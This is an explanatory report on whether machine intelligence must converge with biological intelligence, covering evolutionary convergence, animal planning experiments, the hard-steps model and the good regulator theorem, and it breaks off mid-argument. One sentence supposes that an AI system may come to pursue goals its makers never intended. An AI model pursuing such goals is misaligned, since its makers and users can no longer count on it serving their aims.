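# Whether biological and machine intelligence must converge

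## What would it mean for intelligence to converge?

In biology, convergence means that lineages that start out different independently evolve the same solution to a shared problem or constraint. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, for example, each evolved flight separately. Whether intelligence also converges was long a question only about animals, but capable artificial intelligence (AI) has made it a question about machines too. Animals, people and AI systems all come out of long histories of copying, variation and selection. A machine as broadly capable as a person would have to resemble a person in ways that go well beyond its test results if such histories can lead to only one form of intelligence, but not if they can lead to many.

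Intelligence has no agreed definition, and the answer depends a good deal on the definition used. General intelligence here means the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. A program that plays perfect chess but can do nothing else lacks it, while a crow has some and a person has more. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with general intelligence, and most writers add that it should be at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks.

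This definition covers only achievement. It does not mention neurons, language, consciousness or human motives, so if all generally intelligent systems turned out to share one of those, that would be a discovery. But all generally intelligent systems are broadly competent by definition, so their shared competence is not evidence of convergence.

### Replicators, and how far AI systems are replicators

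The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word "replicator" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), he wanted a more inclusive term than "gene", and he later defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". In his account, good replicators produce many accurate copies, and their lines of copies last a long time.

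*The Replicator in Retrospect* (Godfrey-Smith, 2000) describes how the philosopher David Hull separated two roles that he thought biologists were confusing. A replicator "passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications". An interactor interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, which causes some replicators to leave more copies than others. When moth populations turned darker in the industrial age, the genes were the replicators and the moths were the interactors.

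Dawkins and Hull disagreed about whether a whole organism can be a replicator. Hull thought it could if it reproduced asexually, or if it belonged to a sexual species with little genetic variety. Dawkins thought it never could, because sexual reproduction breaks up each parent's combination of genes and an organism does not pass on the changes its body undergoes during life. He accepted at most the genome of an asexual organism. Godfrey-Smith discusses a further difficulty. On the loosest reading of "copy", far too many things count as replicators, including human thumbs, which give rise to more human thumbs through a long causal chain.

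In this report, a replicator is anything that leaves copies, with variation, where some variants leave more copies than others. This combines Dawkins's wording with the conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin set for natural selection in 1970: variation, heredity and differences in reproductive success. The definition is still loose, and could probably be stretched to cover things it shouldn't, but it describes the process that matters here.

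"Higher replicator" has no settled meaning. Here it is a working term for a lineage of copies whose members build models to guide what they do, which includes animals. Dawkins would presumably object that genes replicate and animals merely carry them. Anyone who prefers his usage can read "lineage of animals" wherever the term applies to animals.

AI systems qualify only in part. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the finished model to an organism and the training run to that organism's development, not its evolution. In this scheme, evolution happens across generations of models. A new model inherits weights (the numbers that training adjusts), design, data or training recipe from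 an older one, developers vary some of these, and the more successful models leave more descendants.

The formal conditions for selection are therefore present, but people do most of the copying and choosing. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* calls this "domesticated evolution" because humans define the benchmarks and control reproduction. This may change. In an April 2026 paper announced by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolutionary biologists and their co-authors warn that AI systems able to undergo Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Hintze's *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) found that very small language models can already replicate with heritable variation, though it is not yet feasible for a large model to reproduce by teaching its offspring.

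### Convergence, shared inheritance and basins

Sharks and dolphins have much the same body shape, although sharks are fish and dolphins descend from mammals that walked on land. The shapes are similar because both animals must push water aside to swim fast, and a body that tapers at both ends wastes less energy doing so. Ichthyosaurs, a group of extinct marine reptiles, evolved the same shape independently.

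Cattle, deer and giraffes all have hooves because they descend from a common ancestor that had them. Biologists call this homology. This report uses the wider term "shared inheritance" for any similarity that comes from a common source, whether an ancestor or a body of training data.

Inherited likeness and likeness that arose independently can look identical, but they support quite different conclusions. The many hoofed species show that hooves are not a serious handicap, but they may all share a single origin, so they give little reason to think that other running animals with a different starting point would grow hooves too. The tapered body arose three separate times, which is much better evidence that something in the problem itself favours it. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of independent origins, so counting similar species (or similar chatbots) can be very misleading.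 LLMs are an awkward case because they learn from human writing and may simply inherit their likeness to people.

A single organ can also be both homologous and convergent. The forelimbs of birds and bats are homologous, because both groups inherited them from early four-limbed land animals. But the forelimbs evolved into wings separately in each group, so the wings are convergent. A bird's wing consists of feathers on a forearm and a fused hand, while a bat's is a membrane stretched over very long fingers. Whether the two wings are alike through convergence or through inheritance therefore depends on which feature is being compared.

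Convergence happens only from certain starting points. A basin is the set of starting points from which selection or training leads to the same outcome, much as rain that falls anywhere in a lake's catchment runs down to the lake. Sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs were all in the same basin before they began to resemble one another. They are vertebrates, with a backbone for the swimming muscles to bend, and most invertebrates that live in the same water look nothing like them. Every convergence depends in this way on an earlier contingency, an accident that could have gone otherwise. Once a lineage has entered the basin, there may be little room for any other result.

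A basin gets wider as the description of the outcome gets vaguer, so it is easy to put its edge in the wrong place. *Phylliroe*, a swimming sea slug, has no bones but has a flattened, rather fish-like body. A lineage can therefore become "a streamlined swimmer" without a backbone, though it presumably needs one to match the shark's outline in some detail, including its fins and tail. Much of the apparent strength of a claim about convergence can come from describing the outcome vaguely.

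The same difficulty arises for intelligence, with more at stake. Suppose that apes, crows and octopuses independently evolved similar ways of solving problems. They all have neurons, bodies they must feed, and ancestors that spent hundreds of millions of years avoiding being eaten. If convergence required any of these, the similarity among animals would tell us very little about machines. If it required only pressure to predict and act in a world with regularities, AI systems may well be converging on the same solutions already. Much of the disagreement about AI is over which conditions are necessary, and the animal cases cannot settle it alone because every animal meets all the candidate conditions.

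### Four levels of likeness

Two systems can be alike in their abilities, their representations (what they encode), their mechanisms (how they compute) or their goals. Likeness in one respect does not guarantee likeness in another. A child and a pocket calculator can both add 47 and 38 correctly, yet they differ in representations, mechanisms and goals.

| Level | The child | The calculator |
|---|---|---|
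| Abilities | Answers 85 | Answers 85 |
| Representations | Decimal digits, plus a rough sense of how large each number is | Decimal digits, commonly stored as groups of four binary digits |
| Mechanisms | Recalled sums and a carried ten, in a brain | Logic circuits that combine voltages |
| Goals | To finish the homework, or to please a teacher | None of its own |

Different systems that add 47 and 38 correctly give the same answer because the task allows only one. Two rules fully determine addition for the counting numbers. Adding zero changes nothing, and raising one of the two numbers by one raises the total by one. In symbols, a + 0 = a and a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1. Starting from 47 + 0 = 47 and applying the second rule 38 times gives 85, so any system that obeys both rules must get 85, whether it is made of neurons, transistors or beads on a wire.

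The child and the calculator both use decimal digits, however, because they inherited them from the same human convention. People count in tens, and engineers built the calculator for people. The task doesn't require base ten, since a computer that adds in pure binary also gets 85.

Mechanisms are harder to compare, partly because the word "mechanism" covers both a procedure and the material that carries it out. The child may add 7 and 8, write down 5, carry the 1, and then add 4, 3 and 1. A machine can go through the same steps in circuits. But the same child may instead add 40 to 47 and subtract 2, so one person can have two mechanisms for one ability. You can't tell from a correct answer which procedure produced it. Mistakes and delays are more informative. A child who forgets to carry writes 75, and 28 + 37 tends to take longer than 23 + 42 because it includes a carry. A working calculator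 shows no such pattern. Researchers comparing brains with neural networks likewise have to look either at the pattern of errors or inside the system.

The scheme adapts one from David Marr, a British neuroscientist who argued in 1982 that an information-processing system needs explaining at three levels. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarizes these as what the system computes and why, which representations and algorithm it uses, and which physical hardware carries out the algorithm. Marr's own example was a cash register. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* puts the theory of addition at the top level, the rule of adding the least significant digits first and carrying at the middle level, and the wires and transistors at the bottom level. The four levels used here separate representations from the procedure that works on them, and they treat goals separately.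 Marr's "why" concerns the purpose of a computation, which for a cash register is its owner's purpose. An AI system may come to pursue goals that its makers never intended, and a comparison with human beings has to allow for such goals.

### Possible, likely or necessary

Claims of convergence also differ in strength and in the evidence they need. Convergence is possible if at least one lineage or system could reach the form in question from a different start, and one good example proves this. Convergence is likely if most of the relevant starting points lead to that form. Showing this requires both several independent origins and some idea of how often lineages in the same circumstances did not reach it.

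Convergence is necessary if no system could meet the stated condition without having the form. Examples alone can't establish this, because a single counterexample would refute it. It requires a proof, or an argument from a constraint that no system could escape, as with addition. How interesting such a claim is also depends on its condition. "Any system that adds correctly gives 85" is necessarily true but nearly empty, while "Any generally intelligent system has roughly human goals" would be extremely important if true and is correspondingly hard to defend.

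The claim that AGI would have to resemble human intelligence does not specify the level at which the two must be alike, such as representations or goals. A theorem about what capable agents must represent might support the claim for representations without showing anything about goals. Because the claim is one of necessity, a single machine with very strange goals would refute it for goals, though that machine might still encode the physical world much as people do.

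### Two opposed starting points

The phrase "the space of possible minds" comes from the philosopher Aaron Sloman, whose 1984 paper on the structure of that space is the starting point for *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014). Sloman expected many sorts of mind, with gaps between them, while others had pictured a single scale from simple to clever. In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), Murray Shanahan includes the minds that have arisen on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that people might build. On this view, human minds occupy a small region of the space, and there is no obvious reason why an artificial mind should be close to them.

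In *The Singular Intelligence Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Mark Daley asks what would follow if there were, in effect, only one possible kind of intelligence. He hypothesizes that any system with enough computing power will inevitably develop the traits that people associate with intelligence, whatever its origin or physical structure. Daley calls this informal proposal "only the roughest sketch of an idea" and leaves readers to supply their own definition of intelligence.

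Daley draws evidence from both AI and animals. Simple AI methods with a lot of computing power have tended to beat elaborate, hand-crafted ones, and language models have gained new abilities when developers did little more than enlarge them. Primates, birds and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) evolved powerful brains separately and with different structures, yet a person can often understand and predict what a crow or an octopus is doing. Daley argues that if the space of possible intelligences were vast and varied, selection would be unlikely to produce such relatable minds repeatedly, and it would be even stranger for machines to turn out relatable too.

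Taken literally, the hypothesis sets too weak a condition. A supercomputer that runs weather forecasts has enormous computing power but shows no sign of developing curiosity or tool use, so the condition must also include selection or training. The argument from crows and octopuses is better, but it concerns only abilities. It may also be biased, because observers call behaviour intelligent when they can make sense of it and might overlook a truly alien intelligence. Daley himself raises the most serious objection to his argument about machines. ChatGPT learned from human text and then from human reactions to its answers, so its familiar manner could have come from its training material.

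The two positions are also less directly opposed than they look, because Sloman was writing about minds and Daley expressly confines himself to intelligence. There could be many kinds of mind, differing in what they feel and want, even if there were only one workable way for any of them to be generally intelligent.

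## Has complex intelligence evolved more than once, and was the human kind bound to appear?

Chimpanzees, ravens and octopuses all use tools, remember what has worked before and solve problems they would never meet in the wild. How much of this they could have inherited depends on their last common ancestors. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) collect the relevant dates in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* People and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Its other descendants include earthworms. People last shared an ancestor with crows and ravens about 300 million years ago, and with elephants about 100 million years ago.

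The chimpanzee and human lines split only about 6 million years ago, so the two species inherited much of what they have in common. Apes and humans therefore count as one origin of complex intelligence. Corvids (crows, ravens and jays) are a second, and octopuses and their relatives are a third. Elephants and dolphins may be further origins, though both, like apes, started from a mammal's brain.

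In mammals and birds, learning and decision-making depend heavily on the upper part of the forebrain, called the pallium, which octopuses lack. Most of a mammal's pallium is cerebral cortex, a sheet of neurons that usually has six layers. Most of a bird's outer pallium consists of clusters of neurons without obvious layers, as *Molecular biology of serotonergic systems in avian brains* describes.

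| | Great apes | Corvids | Octopuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last common ancestor with people | About 6 million years ago (chimpanzees) | About 300 million years ago | At least 560 million years ago |
| Neurons, roughly | 28 billion in a chimpanzee | 2 billion in a raven | 500 million, most of them in the arms |
| Layout | Folded cortex in layers | Clusters of neurons in the pallium | Lobes around the gullet, large optic lobes and a nerve cord in each arm |

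Neuron numbers alone are a poor guide to ability. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported that a raven's pallium has about 1.2 billion neurons, close to the figure for a capuchin monkey, whose brain is much larger. Yet ravens have passed planning tests that monkeys fail.

### Planning and self-control

The best-known of these tests is in Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*. Earlier evidence that corvids plan came mostly from the way they hide food. They do this constantly in the wild, so critics could attribute it to a specialised instinct. Kabadayi and Osvath instead tested ravens on tool use and bartering, for which they have no such instinct. Ravens do not habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild.

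Five hand-raised ravens took part, four in each task. In the tool task, the birds learned that a particular stone opened a box of food and other objects didn't. The next day they saw the loaded box but had no stone. An hour later, in a different place, they could take one object from a tray that held the stone and three useless objects. The box came back 15 minutes later. In the bartering task, the birds had learned to exchange a token for food. They picked tokens from similar trays, and the person who accepted tokens appeared 15 minutes later.

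A bird that chose at random would pick the right object about a quarter of the time. The ravens chose and used the stone in 79% of trials. They picked the token in 143 of 144 choices and later exchanged 78% of those tokens. One female invented a way to open the box without the stone, so the experimenters left her out of the later tool trials. With a 17-hour delay that included a night, the success rates were 89% with the tool and 96% with the token.

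Kabadayi and Osvath then added a small piece of food to the tray. The ravens always ate it when the tray held nothing useful, but they passed it over for the stone or token in about 73% of trials, because either could get them better food 15 minutes later. When the better food was closer in time and space, they chose the stone or token every time. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that a bird that simply liked the stone would have chosen it equally often in both cases.

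Alex Taylor, who studies crows, told National Geographic, in *We Knew Ravens Are Smart. But Not This Smart* (2017), that the ravens might not have been thinking about the future at all. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018) supports this doubt with simulations in which a simple learner learns a value for each object from its past association with food. Before the first test, training gives the stone and the token high values and the useless objects low ones. The simulated learner then picks the right object without representing any future event. The simulations also reproduced the difference between the results for ravens and those for great apes.

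A later experiment makes that explanation harder to defend. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) showed crows a baited apparatus, offered them five objects five minutes later, and gave them access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. The right tool depended on which apparatus the crow had seen, so always preferring the same object would not have been enough. However, Boeckle and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still don't agree on whether animals plan for specific future events.

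Researchers have run fewer such tests on cephalopods. In 2021 Alexandra Schnell and colleagues gave six common cuttlefish a choice between two chambers with transparent doors. One held a piece of prawn they could eat immediately. The other held live shrimp, which cuttlefish prefer, but its door opened only after a delay. The cuttlefish waited for the shrimp, and their longest waits ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. They mostly did not wait when they had learned that the door would stay shut. Cuttlefish that did better in a separate learning test also waited longer. This is evidence of self-control, but the task was much easier than the ravens' because the shrimp was visible throughout.

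So abilities have converged, at least in self-control and flexible tool use. The experiments provide much less evidence about mechanisms. New Caledonian crows (Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues, 2009, *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*) and great apes (Martin-Ordas, Schumacher and Call, 2012, *Sequential Tool Use in Great Apes*) can both use up to three tools in sequence to reach food. But Wimpenny and colleagues point out that quite different cognitive processes could produce this behaviour, so researchers have to look inside the brain to compare mechanisms.

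### How birds and mammals build similar circuits

Birds and mammals process sights and sounds through similar circuits in the pallium. Signals arrive at one group of neurons, pass through intermediate groups and leave from another. Anatomists have disagreed for decades about whether the two lineages inherited this arrangement from their common ancestor or evolved it separately. Two papers published together in *Science* in 2025 bear on the question.

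Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, studied chicks, geckos and mice. (Amniotes are the group that contains reptiles, birds and mammals.) They recorded when and where each neuron forms in the embryo and which genes it uses. The finished circuits are alike in the three species, but neurons at equivalent points in the circuit form at different times and in different regions, and their patterns of gene activity diverge early in development. If the circuits were inherited from a common ancestor, one would expect matching neurons to form in matching places and at roughly the same times.

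In the companion paper, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) compared neurons from chickens with those of mice and reptiles. Most inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, belong to types that all these animals share. Excitatory neurons, which activate others, are also similar in and around the hippocampus, a region important for memory, but have diverged greatly elsewhere in the pallium. The researchers also found that two parts of the chicken's pallium with different embryonic origins end up with very similar neurons, so neurons seem to have converged even within a single brain.

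The title of the AlphaGalileo press release, *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals*, slightly overstates the case. Birds and mammals inherited many of the same components, then separately assembled them into comparable circuits. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* (2026) describes a long-standing, unresolved debate about how many basic divisions the pallium has and which of them correspond across species.

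At the level of mechanisms, then, the overall wiring converged, while the cells show a mixture of inheritance and divergence. Neither *Science* paper measured what the neurons encode, so whether representations converged remains an open question. The animals' goals are not evidence of convergence, because all of them worked for food, which any animal needs.

The octopus is more distantly related to us than the raven is, but even its intelligence did not evolve completely independently of ours. The eyes of octopuses, flies and people differ greatly in anatomy, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and they share some control genes, such as *PAX6*, that were already present in the common ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some equally obscure inheritance from that wormlike ancestor could have made it possible for complex brains to evolve later in several lineages.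 Neurons are an obvious candidate. The animal evidence therefore supports the view that complex intelligence can evolve from a fairly wide range of starting points, but only among creatures with nervous systems.

### Would evolution produce people a second time?

No lineage in the animal record except our own has reached human-level intelligence. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought such intelligence probably would not evolve again. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he imagined rewinding the history of life to the time of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed about half a billion years old, and letting it run again. Many animals in that bed have strange body plans that soon vanished. Gould saw no sign that the groups that survived were superior, so he thought a second run would probably have different survivors and no people.

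Simon Conway Morris, who had described many of those same fossils, came to the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he listed many convergences, from camera-like eyes to farming by ants, and argued that life keeps arriving at a limited number of workable forms. On this view, it hardly matters which particular worm survived the Cambrian, because some other lineage would eventually have filled the same role. He thought something like human intelligence was close to inevitable once complex life had begun, though he suspected that life itself might be very rare.

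Gould and Conway Morris disagree partly because Gould was asking about people, or something close to them, while Conway Morris was asking about a role, that of a "large-brained social animal that uses tools". Many more evolutionary paths could lead to that role than to a primate with hands and grammar. But even under the broader description, something that builds radio telescopes has evolved only once.

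In 1995, the biologist Ernst Mayr argued that human-like intelligence is very improbable because it has evolved only once. Image-forming eyes, by contrast, evolved perhaps 40 times, and *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) reports his conclusion that they are therefore "not at all improbable". Mayr was arguing against the astronomer Carl Sagan, who believed that natural selection rewards being clever. According to *The Astrobiological Cat* (Slijepcevic, 2019), Mayr replied that bacteria survive every sort of catastrophe, whereas clever species invent technologies that can destroy them.

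Charles Lineweaver, an astrophysicist, uses geography to extend the argument. Australia, South America, Madagascar and New Zealand each spent tens of millions of years largely cut off from the rest of the world, which made them, in effect, separate experiments. He argues that if a niche for human-like intelligence always existed, animals on some of these lands should have been evolving to fill it, but none did. Lineweaver also distrusts graphs that show brains growing steadily larger over time, because people draw them by choosing the biggest-brained species and tracing its ancestors backwards. Choosing elephants and tracing their ancestors' noses in the same way would show a trend towards the trunk.

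This is a good objection to the idea that human-like intelligence appears quickly wherever animals have the chance, but it is less effective against the idea that it would appear eventually. Modern humans spread from Africa to every habitable continent within roughly 100,000 years, while such a species might take tens of millions of years to evolve. The first one would almost certainly find no equivalent on the other continents, even if each continent would have produced its own given another 50 million years. The isolated lands also had no apes, unlike Africa. Lineweaver could fairly answer that this supports his point, because the basin is narrow if human-like intelligence can only evolve from apes. Lesser intelligence did appear in some of these places, such as New Zealand, which has the kea, a parrot that is remarkably good at puzzles.

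### A case in which biologists could rerun evolution

Richard Lenski has used bacteria to do something similar to rerunning evolution on a continent. In 1988 he founded twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from the same ancestral strain. Each lives in a flask with a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and a lot of citrate, which they normally can't take in when oxygen is present. Every day the laboratory moves a hundredth of each population to a fresh flask, and at regular intervals it freezes a sample.

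All twelve populations adapted in similar ways, growing faster on glucose and evolving larger cells. But only one population evolved the ability to use citrate in the presence of oxygen, after about 31,500 generations. This additional food supply allowed it to grow to several times its former density.

The ability to use citrate could have come from a rare mutation that might have occurred in any of the populations at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations in that population. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested this in 2008 by thawing samples from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. A small number of the replays produced citrate users, all from cells frozen after about generation 20,000. The ancestor and the early cells never produced any, even over trillions of cells, so something in the population's earlier history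 had made the change possible.

Later work on the genome showed that the bacteria had always carried a gene for a citrate transporter, but that it was inactive in the presence of oxygen. The change happened when an accidental duplication placed a copy of the gene beside a genetic switch that is active when oxygen is present.

Those who side with Gould often cite this case, but in 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich selected *E. coli* directly for growth on citrate and obtained dozens of citrate-using strains, some of them within about 100 generations. An outcome that took one population 15 years, and that eleven others did not reach, was fairly routine when the conditions rewarded each step towards it. How likely an outcome is therefore depends on the starting point and the kind of selection. Even if natural selection on Earth was unlikely to produce human-like intelligence,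 a process that selects for intelligence itself might not be.

### What our own existence can tell us

The bare fact that people evolved also doesn't show whether human-level intelligence was likely to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life. In the other, it requires so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10^1000 of them. In either case, everyone who can wonder about the question lives on a planet where it happened. This is an observation selection effect, in which the process that produces observers also filters what they can observe.

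Evidence from repeated evolution partly avoids this selection effect. Our existence guarantees that intelligence arose in our own ancestry, but it does not require that clever birds evolved too. Suppose we start with two equally likely hypotheses, that animals as clever as ravens evolve outside the observers' own lineage on 1% of planets with observers like us, or that they do so on 100%. Finding ravens on our planet has a 1% chance under the first hypothesis and is certain under the second, so the odds move from 1:1 to 100:1 in favour of the second. Shulman and Bostrom do the same calculation for echolocation. Such evidence counts against the view that an enormous obstacle stood between the first simple nervous systems and the brain of a raven or an octopus.

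The escape is only partial, for three reasons. Luck could still lie in something all these lineages share, such as the Earth's geology or the first neurons. Octopus or corvid intelligence might also be a dead end, like a chess program that can beat any person but can't be extended to other tasks. And the sum doesn't cover the gap between a raven and a person, because only our lineage has crossed it. Shulman lists three options in a set of slides: human-level intelligence is relatively easy to evolve, it is a hard step from the level of a chimpanzee or crow, or our wormlike ancestor happened to have a nervous system that evolution could easily extend.

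This reasoning relies on the self-sampling assumption, under which observers should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers in some class. A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, adds that one's own existence favours hypotheses on which there are many observers. The answer changes under this rule. If the two planetary possibilities start out equally probable, easy intelligence becomes 10^1000 times as probable as hard intelligence, before considering any fossil evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that some will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. The rule also makes it certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, provided one initially gives that possibility a probability above zero.

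### The hard-steps model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of our appearance to infer how likely intelligence was to evolve. People appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the Sun's main lifetime is about 10 billion years. Carter saw no reason why biological evolution and the burning of a star should take similar amounts of time. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we would expect the Earth to be younger. If it usually took far longer, it would evolve on only a few planets, and late, as it did on ours. He therefore inferred that evolution had passed through one or more "hard steps". In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he defines these as essential steps that were unlikely to occur in the time available.

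The mathematics is short. Suppose that *n* hard steps must happen in order, each with a small and constant chance per year. The probability that all of them have happened by time *t* is then roughly proportional to *tⁿ*. Now consider only the lucky planets, where the last step happened before the end of the habitable period *T*. Among these, the share that had finished by time *t* is (*t*/*T*)ⁿ, and the average finishing time is

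*T* × *n*/(*n* + 1).

With one hard step, success comes on average halfway through the habitable period. With four, it comes 80% of the way through. These averages don't depend on how unlikely each hard step is, so timing can suggest how many hard steps there were but not how hard they were. Robin Hanson illustrates this with a burglar who has one hour to pick several locks. If we hear only about the burglars who succeed, a lock that would normally take ten hours and one that would take a million years will both seem to have taken about a quarter of an hour.

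Carter's 10 billion years fits a single step quite well. Later climate models suggest that the Earth will be habitable for only about 5 or 6 billion years in all, which raises the estimate to about four steps. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, lowers it again by allowing for long delays. For example, after microbes evolved oxygen-producing photosynthesis, oxygen took hundreds of millions of years to build up in the air. If such delays add up to *D* years, the average becomes (*nT* + *D*)/(*n* + 1). With *T* at 5.7 billion years and *D* at 1.5 billion, two steps give 4.3 billion years and three give 4.65 billion, and the actual figure is in between. Watson's candidates for the steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, the complex cell that animals and plants have in common, and the emergence of humans.

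Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. A step is usually considered hard because it appears to have happened only once, but they offer other explanations for that. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving a trace. The first lineage to take it may have occupied the niche and kept later ones out. Or it may have changed the planet so much that no other lineage could follow, as when photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen and ended the conditions in which life began.

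An apparent single origin can be misleading. Biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired photosynthesis directly from bacteria only once, in the ancestors of algae and land plants, until they recognised that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done something very similar 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would never have known about it.

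Mills and colleagues suggest that humans appeared late because the Earth took so long to become habitable for them. People need an atmosphere with at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen, and the Earth did not reliably have that until about 400 million years ago, when 91% of its history had already passed. Carter had treated all of that history as time in which people might have evolved. If Mills and colleagues are right, our late arrival is not evidence that our evolution was improbable. They don't claim that this refutes the hard-steps model or that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable.

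The argument from Mills and colleagues seems to me stronger for the early steps than for the human one. A lack of oxygen explains why no species built a radio telescope a billion years ago, but not why none did in the 400 million years before us. Watson makes much the same point, and keeps human emergence on his list for that reason. Mills and colleagues reply that most components of human intelligence exist in other animals, and that our ancestors may have driven close rivals such as the Neanderthals to extinction. That is possible, but Neanderthals shared most of their evolutionary history with us, so they would not count as a separate origin from a distant starting point.

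Telescopes may eventually settle part of this question. If many other Earth-like planets have oxygen-rich atmospheres that only life could explain, the case for photosynthesis as a hard step no longer holds. The step to human intelligence would need a different test, a search for signs of alien technology.

### Is human intelligence a ceiling?

Miles (2024) claims in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* that human intelligence required a one-in-a-billion event and is the highest level natural selection can reach on any planet.

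He argues that cleverer animals are better at cheating one another, so their groups have to stay small. Chimpanzees, for example, rarely live in groups of more than a hundred. Small groups can't support the division of labour and the teaching across generations that advanced thought needs, and this sets his lower ceiling. Our ancestors broke through it when their brains became complex enough for language and shared ideas, which can hold together thousands of strangers. But from then on, he says, culture rather than genes shaped behaviour, so natural selection had nothing left to act on and intelligence stopped rising.

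The last step in Miles's argument doesn't follow. People with culture still differ in their genes and in how many children they raise, so natural selection can still act on them. Culture can also create new selection. After some peoples took up dairy herding, long after language began, genes for digesting milk in adulthood spread among them. For selection not to act on intelligence, intelligence would have to make no difference to how many children anyone raises, in any society, for as long as the species lasts. Miles offers no evidence for that. His prediction that extraterrestrials will have an average IQ of about 100 doesn't help, since 100 is the score that test designers assign to the human average.

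A weaker version of the claim, that human intelligence has levelled off, is quite plausible. Large brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature, and a person who can use other people's ideas may gain little from a slightly better brain. But this trade-off would be specific to one kind of animal and would shift if the drawbacks of a large brain changed, so it doesn't set a limit for every species in the universe. Miles himself applies the ceiling only to intelligence that evolves naturally, which excludes machines.

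He does draw a conclusion about machines' goals. Only one species in more than a billion has escaped what he calls a world without compassion, so he infers that AGI developed by imitating biology is a billion times more likely to lack compassion than to have it. The count is doubtful, since Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that attributes empathy to elephants. More importantly, the species are related, so they are not a billion independent trials, and none of them is evidence of how often a training process run by people would produce a compassionate system. It is reasonable to worry about an AI system without compassion, but this estimate gives no additional reason to.

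## Must a capable agent model its environment?

Ravens that saved a stone for a box they would meet again 15 minutes later may have foreseen using it, or may only have learned to value it. Many clever performances by people and machines are ambiguous in the same way. A world model is internal information that is enough to predict what will happen next in an environment, including after the agent's own actions. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need one. He said that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can keep looking at it instead of storing a copy.

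If Brooks was right, capable agents might have very little in common on the inside. Otherwise, any two capable agents in the same world would have to hold at least some of the same information about it, whether evolution or engineers produced them. Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to settle by proof whether he was right.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt to answer this question is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). The paper studies regulators, which keep outcomes steady despite disturbances. Its examples include an airport control tower that has to cope with snow, and a hunter who has to hit a pheasant whatever angle it flies past at. In the paper's setting, events occur in the system, the regulator responds with actions, and each combination of event and action produces an outcome. The best regulators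 are those that give the outcomes the lowest entropy, which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and rises as the outcomes become more varied.

The theorem shows that the simplest of these best regulators has one fixed response to each event. If a regulator responded to the same event in two ways that led to different outcomes, it could make the outcomes less varied by favouring whichever one is already more common overall, so it would not be one of the best. All of a best regulator's responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without making the outcomes more varied.

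Conant and Ashby called the resulting regulator a model because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". They concluded that the brain, so far as it is successful and efficient, must learn by forming models of its environment. But they acknowledged that a regulator that isn't a model could be equally successful, though it would be more complicated than necessary.

Critics accept the proof but object to the word "model". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the mapping may assign the same action to every event. Suppose the outcome is whether a door stays shut, and the regulator can bolt it. A bolted door stays shut whoever pushes, so the simplest of the best regulators bolts it every time. This satisfies the theorem, but the regulator's behaviour reveals nothing about who pushes or how hard. Even a mapping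 with varied responses only lists what to do, and needn't predict what will happen next. The measure of success is also odd, since a heating system that kept a house at exactly 60°C would score perfectly.

Wentworth (2021) also criticizes the theorem in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, where the discussion cites the mathematician John Baez's doubt that the 1970 paper proves what it sets out to prove. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* defends the result as "pretty neat" but leaves aside what counts as a model, which is what most of the disagreement is about. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, report that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model. They take this as a sign that the theorem doesn't easily extend beyond its restricted setting, and they propose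 a different theorem.

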